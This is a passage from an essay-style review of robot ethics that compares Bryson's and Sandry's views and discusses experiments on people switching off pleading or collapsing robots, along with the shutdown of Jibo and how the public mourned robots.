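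Bryson would agree with much of Sandry's advice to designers but reject the idea that people owe robots anything. She used "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and later dropped the line from her talks because the word can't be separated from its human history. She argues that people decide what a robot wants and whether it minds anything. A robot has no reason to suffer from neglect or insults unless someone builds it that way, so builders have a duty to make robots to which nobody owes anything. If they fail, owners will spend limited time and affection on machines, and companies and armies will blame machines for their own decisions. *Machines and the face of ethics* (2016), a critique of philosophers who extend ethics to artifacts, similarly suggests that doing so may reflect a fantasy of avoiding responsibility.

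Bryson also wrote about a house fire. She said that a robot's "brain" should be backed up continuously off-site and its body mass-produced, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a burning building, and that owners should know their robots will never "die". Eight years later, Sandry uses the same fire and the same remote storage without citing her. Bryson's version is stricter because she requires the backup to exist, while Sandry says only that the robot should not *appear* able to die. Sandry surely wants a real backup too, but a robot could meet her wording by seeming immortal, even if it would be lost when its maker went out of business.

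Bryson also sees a danger in the control that Sandry finds reassuring. An owner who has done something embarrassing can delete it from the robot's memory, and one who is bored can turn the robot off. Bryson thinks this convenience may tempt people to prefer robots to other people. A robot friend with a humor setting could be tempting for the same reason, even if the setting clearly shows that it is a machine.

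Bryson concludes that people have obligations *regarding* robots but not really *to* them, much as they do with a rare car or a work of art. This could cover most of what Sandry describes, including maintaining a robot properly and making good use of its abilities. The two views would differ over an owner who insults a robot every evening, in private and without damaging it. Bryson might regret the wasted time, but she would not think the owner had wronged the robot. Sandry's new kind of obligation might forbid the insults, but she would first have to explain what people owe a machine that insults can't hurt.

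## Experiments and robot shutdowns since 2018

Every iCat in the Eindhoven experiment begged to stay on, so the researchers could not measure how much the begging mattered. In July 2018, four months before Sandry's essay came out, Horstmann and colleagues published an experiment in which only some of the robots pleaded. They also varied how much the robot talked like a machine, which makes their study a partial test of Sandry's advice to designers.

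### A plea from a machinelike speaker

The researchers, at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, analyzed the behavior of 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, supposedly to test a new algorithm. The two planned a week of activities together, and then Nao asked either-or questions, such as whether the person preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose Nao's replies from a script.

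With some participants Nao was sociable. It said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, mentioned its upcoming birthday and claimed to like sunshine even though it didn't get a tan. With the others it was "functional", meaning polite but impersonal, and made remarks such as "You have now answered four out of sixteen questions."

Afterwards, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and that participants could switch Nao off if they liked. This was gentler than the instruction in Eindhoven and included no warning that the robot would lose its memory. In about half of the sessions, Nao then begged the person not to switch it off and said it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

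Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left Nao on, while only one of the 42 who didn't hear it left it on. Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

Whether Nao had been sociable or functional made no significant difference to this choice. It did affect how long people waited before switching off a pleading robot, but in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction.

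| Nao's talk | Plea | Mean hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Yes | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Social | Yes | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Functional | No | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Social | No | 5.1 | 2.2 |

This result is a problem for Sandry's argument. A robot that counts off the remaining questions reminds people fairly steadily that it is a machine. If such reminders temper people's responses, the functional Nao's plea should have been easier to ignore, yet people took more than twice as long to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea surprised them. They were used to an impersonal device and suddenly had to make sense of its fear, while the others had been hearing about Nao's feelings for ten minutes. This is a guess made after the fact, and curiosity is another possible explanation. The plea and the functional talk lengthened hesitation mainly among people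 who were keen on technology, and some of them may have been waiting to see what the robot would do next.

The timing is better than in the 2007 experiment in one respect, because the clock started only after the plea ended. But the standard deviation in the slowest group was larger than the mean, which suggests that a few people waited a very long time. The averages also exclude the 13 people who left the pleading robot on, presumably among those it affected most. The researchers collected ratings of animacy but used only the likeability ratings in their analysis. When they suggest that the plea made Nao seem more alive, they are inferring this from people's behavior, much as Bartneck and colleagues did.

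Sandry could reply that a robot that says it is scared has stopped communicating as a machine. The functional Nao presented itself clearly as a machine for ten minutes, then contradicted this by pleading not to be switched off. It also had a humanoid body and a voice. Without a plea, people switched off both versions in about five seconds. The experiment therefore supports Sandry's advice that robots should not appear able to die more strongly than it supports her hope that machinelike communication will temper people's responses.

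People liked the Nao less when its talk was functional, and this in turn slightly reduced the stress they reported after switching it off. Sandry might welcome the reduced stress, but she expects designers to worry that reminding people a robot is a machine will weaken their connection with it. Here, machinelike talk seems to have made the experience easier by weakening that connection. The experiment had no robot like TARS, which is both funny and frank about being a machine, unless the joke about the tan counts.

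People with strongly negative attitudes toward robots took about the same time to switch Nao off whatever it said. According to Oberlender and Erel's *It was Tragic* (2025), Őrsi and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people with positive attitudes were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. If so, reminders would matter most for enthusiasts, who are also the most likely to buy a robot.

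### An industrial arm that seemed to die

Oberlender and Erel ran their own experiment at Reichman University in Israel, using an industrial arm with seven joints and no face or voice. Forty students, one at a time, sorted screws by length for about two minutes while the arm leaned toward them, scanned the screws and nodded. A researcher had told the students that the arm was collecting data to learn the task, and afterwards asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating.

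For 20 of the students, the button cut power to all the motors at once, which is how robots usually shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the other 20, the arm folded slowly into itself before losing power. The researchers had designed this movement to look like falling asleep.

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 students who saw the abrupt stop described it negatively, saying, for instance, that the arm looked as if it was dying. One called it "tragic". Only 3 of the 20 who saw the folding movement described it negatively. The rest said, for example, that the arm was going to sleep or had gently returned to its place. Eighteen students in the abrupt group wanted a different movement, and some proposed a slow fold similar to the one the other group saw.

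The word "dying" may not mean much by itself, since people also say that their phone died, as Carter, Reig and colleagues point out in *Death of a Robot* (2020). Someone in the abrupt group said that the arm "broke its neck", which goes further. Oberlender and Erel's report that all 40 students anthropomorphized the movement seems too strong, since "It returned to its home area" and "I thought it broke down for a moment" are ordinary descriptions of a machine. The arm had also spent two minutes acting interested in the students' work, so the experiment can't show how people would see an arm that had only been doing a job.

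Before the interviews, the students had rated the arm on five-point scales. Those who had seen it fold rated it more likeable (3.84 against 3.49), more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05) and more animate (3.09 against 2.68) than those who had seen it collapse.

The animacy ratings reveal a conflict between Sandry's aims of showing that the robot is a machine and avoiding the appearance of death. The abrupt stop accurately reflected how the machine works, because an arm whose motors lose power can't hold itself up, but the stop also looked like death. The folding movement avoided that impression by imitating something living creatures do, which made the arm seem more alive. Sandry had noticed a similar problem with Jibo, whose talk of dreams made an ordinary sleep mode seem more lifelike.

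The conflict may be milder than it appears from the ratings. One of the animacy scales runs from "dead" to "alive", and students filled it in soon after watching the arm collapse or fold, so some low scores may just describe the collapse. Even the folding arm scored only about the middle of the scale. The ratings also didn't measure whether students forgot that the arm was a machine, which is Sandry's concern.

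Designers may also be able to satisfy both aims. Some students who saw the folding movement described a machine going back to its base and did not mention sleep. Designers could encourage that interpretation by having the arm park itself and display a message that its data is safe. Oberlender and Erel could test this by adding a third group to their experiment.

### The end of Jibo

Jibo's owners had no say in what happened to their robots. The company laid off most of its employees in June 2018 and sold its assets to an investment firm in November, according to Tangermann's *Discontinued Robot Assistant Announces Its Own Death*. In *Jibo's goodbye* (2019), Meekins, the founder of another robotics company, called Jibo an expensive toy that could do nothing a smartphone couldn't. It couldn't pick things up, and it had few of the nonhuman abilities that Sandry values in robots.

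In March 2019, Jibo robots began telling their owners that "the servers out there that let me do what I do" would soon be turned off. The robot thanked them for having it around, asked them to say hello to the more advanced robots they might own someday, and then danced. Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* reported that most of its menu buttons would still work, but that it would no longer understand anyone who said "Hey Jibo".

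Pieraccini had imagined Jibo's stored personality outliving its body, but the bodies outlasted the service that the personality depended on. In *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, written for Wired, Jeffrey Van Camp said of his own robot, "His body will remain, but the Jibo I know will be gone." His robot had already started going limp with a blank screen, then working again hours later.

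Remote storage would protect a Jibo's memories from a house fire, but it put every Jibo at risk if one company failed. Sandry recommends saving a robot's memories, and Jibo's end suggests that owners should also be able to access them without the manufacturer. A copy kept at home would help, as long as the robot's software could run without the company's servers. The problem also affects later robots, since the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, closed in 2024.

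The farewell speech also made Jibo's machine nature clear, as Sandry wants, by telling owners that it depended on servers, but it sounded like the goodbye of a dying friend, which she warns against. Christal White, an owner in Texas, was annoyed that Jibo interrupted her conference calls and was thinking of moving it to a spare bedroom. When she heard about the shutdown, "My heart broke," she said in WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'*. She compared Jibo to a husband's annoying dog that his wife realizes she loved all along. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest post by a former doctoral student of Breazeal's, reports that the podcaster Tom Guarriello choked up at the goodbye and his partner shed a tear.

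None of this shows that the owners had forgotten Jibo was a machine. White knew about the servers and was still sad, and people can grieve for things they never thought were alive. Reporters also had more reason to quote owners who were upset than owners who had lost interest in Jibo.

The IEEE Spectrum post suggests that people may also simply get bored. Critics often said that home robots' tricks were fun for a while but soon got old, and the post's author agrees that "canned simplicity" kept people from staying interested. Sandry thought that knowing a robot for a long time might make it harder to switch off, but the robot could instead seem less alive as its owner learns its routines. White's case, however, suggests that an owner can be both tired of a robot and attached to it.

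### How the public mourned

Carter and colleagues studied a broader range of reactions by collecting tweets from the week after the end of each of three robots: Jibo, another home robot called Kuri, and Opportunity, a Mars rover that NASA lost contact with. For comparison, they did the same for the deaths of three celebrities and three famous animals, and for the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral. They removed names and other clues from a sample of the tweets and asked 354 people online to guess whether each was about a human, an animal, a robot, an object or something else. They also counted words in a larger set of tweets.

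| Subject of the tweets | Guesses of "human" | "It" as a share of pronouns counted | Tweets with "R.I.P." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three celebrities | 92–96% | 7–21% | 51–72% |
| Three animals | 76–85% | 10–11% | 52–56% |
| Opportunity | 63% | 30% | 9% |
| Jibo | 45% | 48% | 5% |
| Kuri | 38% | 63% | 4% |
| Notre-Dame | 54% | 59% | 0.4% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that people mourn robots in much the same words as living things, but keep some language for the living. The second claim is better supported. "R.I.P." appeared in more than half of the tweets about each celebrity and animal, but in fewer than one in ten about any robot. The first is weaker because people guessed "human" more often for tweets about a burning cathedral than for tweets about Jibo, so mourning something in words that suit a person doesn't show that the mourner saw it as alive.

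This looks rather like tempered anthropomorphism. One person wrote that humans can't help anthropomorphizing inanimate objects, then thanked Opportunity's team at NASA for its work.

It is also surprising that Opportunity drew the most humanlike language, since it had no social abilities and few of the people tweeting had ever seen it, while Jibo had been designed to make friends. Carter and colleagues point to the rover's fame and the years people had spent hearing about it, including at school and through the Twitter account it shared with another rover, Spirit. Sandry observes that the stories designers and the media tell about the "lives" of robots encourage people to see them as family or teammates. The response to Opportunity suggests that such stories can matter more than anything the robot does. If so, a reminder built into the robot may have little effect on people who know it mainly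 through these stories.

The comparison with Jibo is shaky, though, because the larger set contained 4,824 tweets about Opportunity and only 192 about Jibo. The researchers also think most people who tweeted about Jibo knew a lot about robots, which could explain why they were less inclined to talk about it as a person.

In research that Oberlender and Erel summarize, Kamino and colleagues interviewed robot owners and repair companies and found that owners often spoke of a robot's "treatment" or "hospitalization". Companies sent owners updates on repairs and offered funerals for robots that could not be repaired. These funerals are a harder case for Sandry than the death of a Tamagotchi, because they may comfort owners whose robots were never meant to die.

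### Sandry's work after the essay

Other scholars seem to have published little about the 2018 essay. Carter and colleagues don't cite it, although their subject is very close to Sandry's. Sandry has since moved from writing about other people's robots to working with a company that builds them, Honda Research Institute Japan. She joined a research consortium around its tabletop robot Haru, which has animated eyes and a colored mouth. In 2021 she published *Art, Design and Communication Theory in Creating the Communicative Social Robot 'Haru'* with Gomez and Nakamura, according to the publication list on her blog, Zigzaggery.

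Haru is closer to Jibo than to TARS, since its makers set out to build an "emotive, anthropomorphic" robot. In a 2020 talk that she posted on Zigzaggery, Sandry analysed Haru with the same communication theories she used in the essay. She suggested thinking of it as *kawaii*, a Japanese word usually translated as "cute", which she connects with playfulness and the ability to surprise. She also drew on Caudwell and Lacey (2019), who think social robots may need to seem to have more going on than the user knows.

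In 2018 Sandry worried that Jibo's unpredictable answers would make it seem alive, but by 2020 her emphasis had shifted, and she treated surprise as part of a robot's otherness. The two views are compatible if the surprise comes from something the robot really senses or does differently, and not from a made-up dream. The talk also partly answers the objection that an obedient robot like TARS has little otherness, because Sandry now wanted a robot to be more than a "compliant communicator", with the potential to act on its own and call for people's attention.

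She also coauthored *Unsocial Robots* (Aylett, Gomez and colleagues, 2023), which is harsher about robots sold as companions. *Unsocial Robots* argues that "flunkies, yes-men and pretend friends" have little long-term use, and that social robots have a better future as mediators and facilitators within groups of people. That role is closer to TARS's place in a crew than to the relationship between one owner and one robot that Jibo's makers had promoted.

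When a Haru robot reached her office at the end of 2022, Sandry posted a photograph of it switched off and left her readers to decide whether it was asleep, dead or comatose. She had called both Jibo and TARS "he" in the 2018 essay, but now wrote that she had trained herself to call robots "it". She also admitted that she talked to Haru a lot, whether it was on or off.
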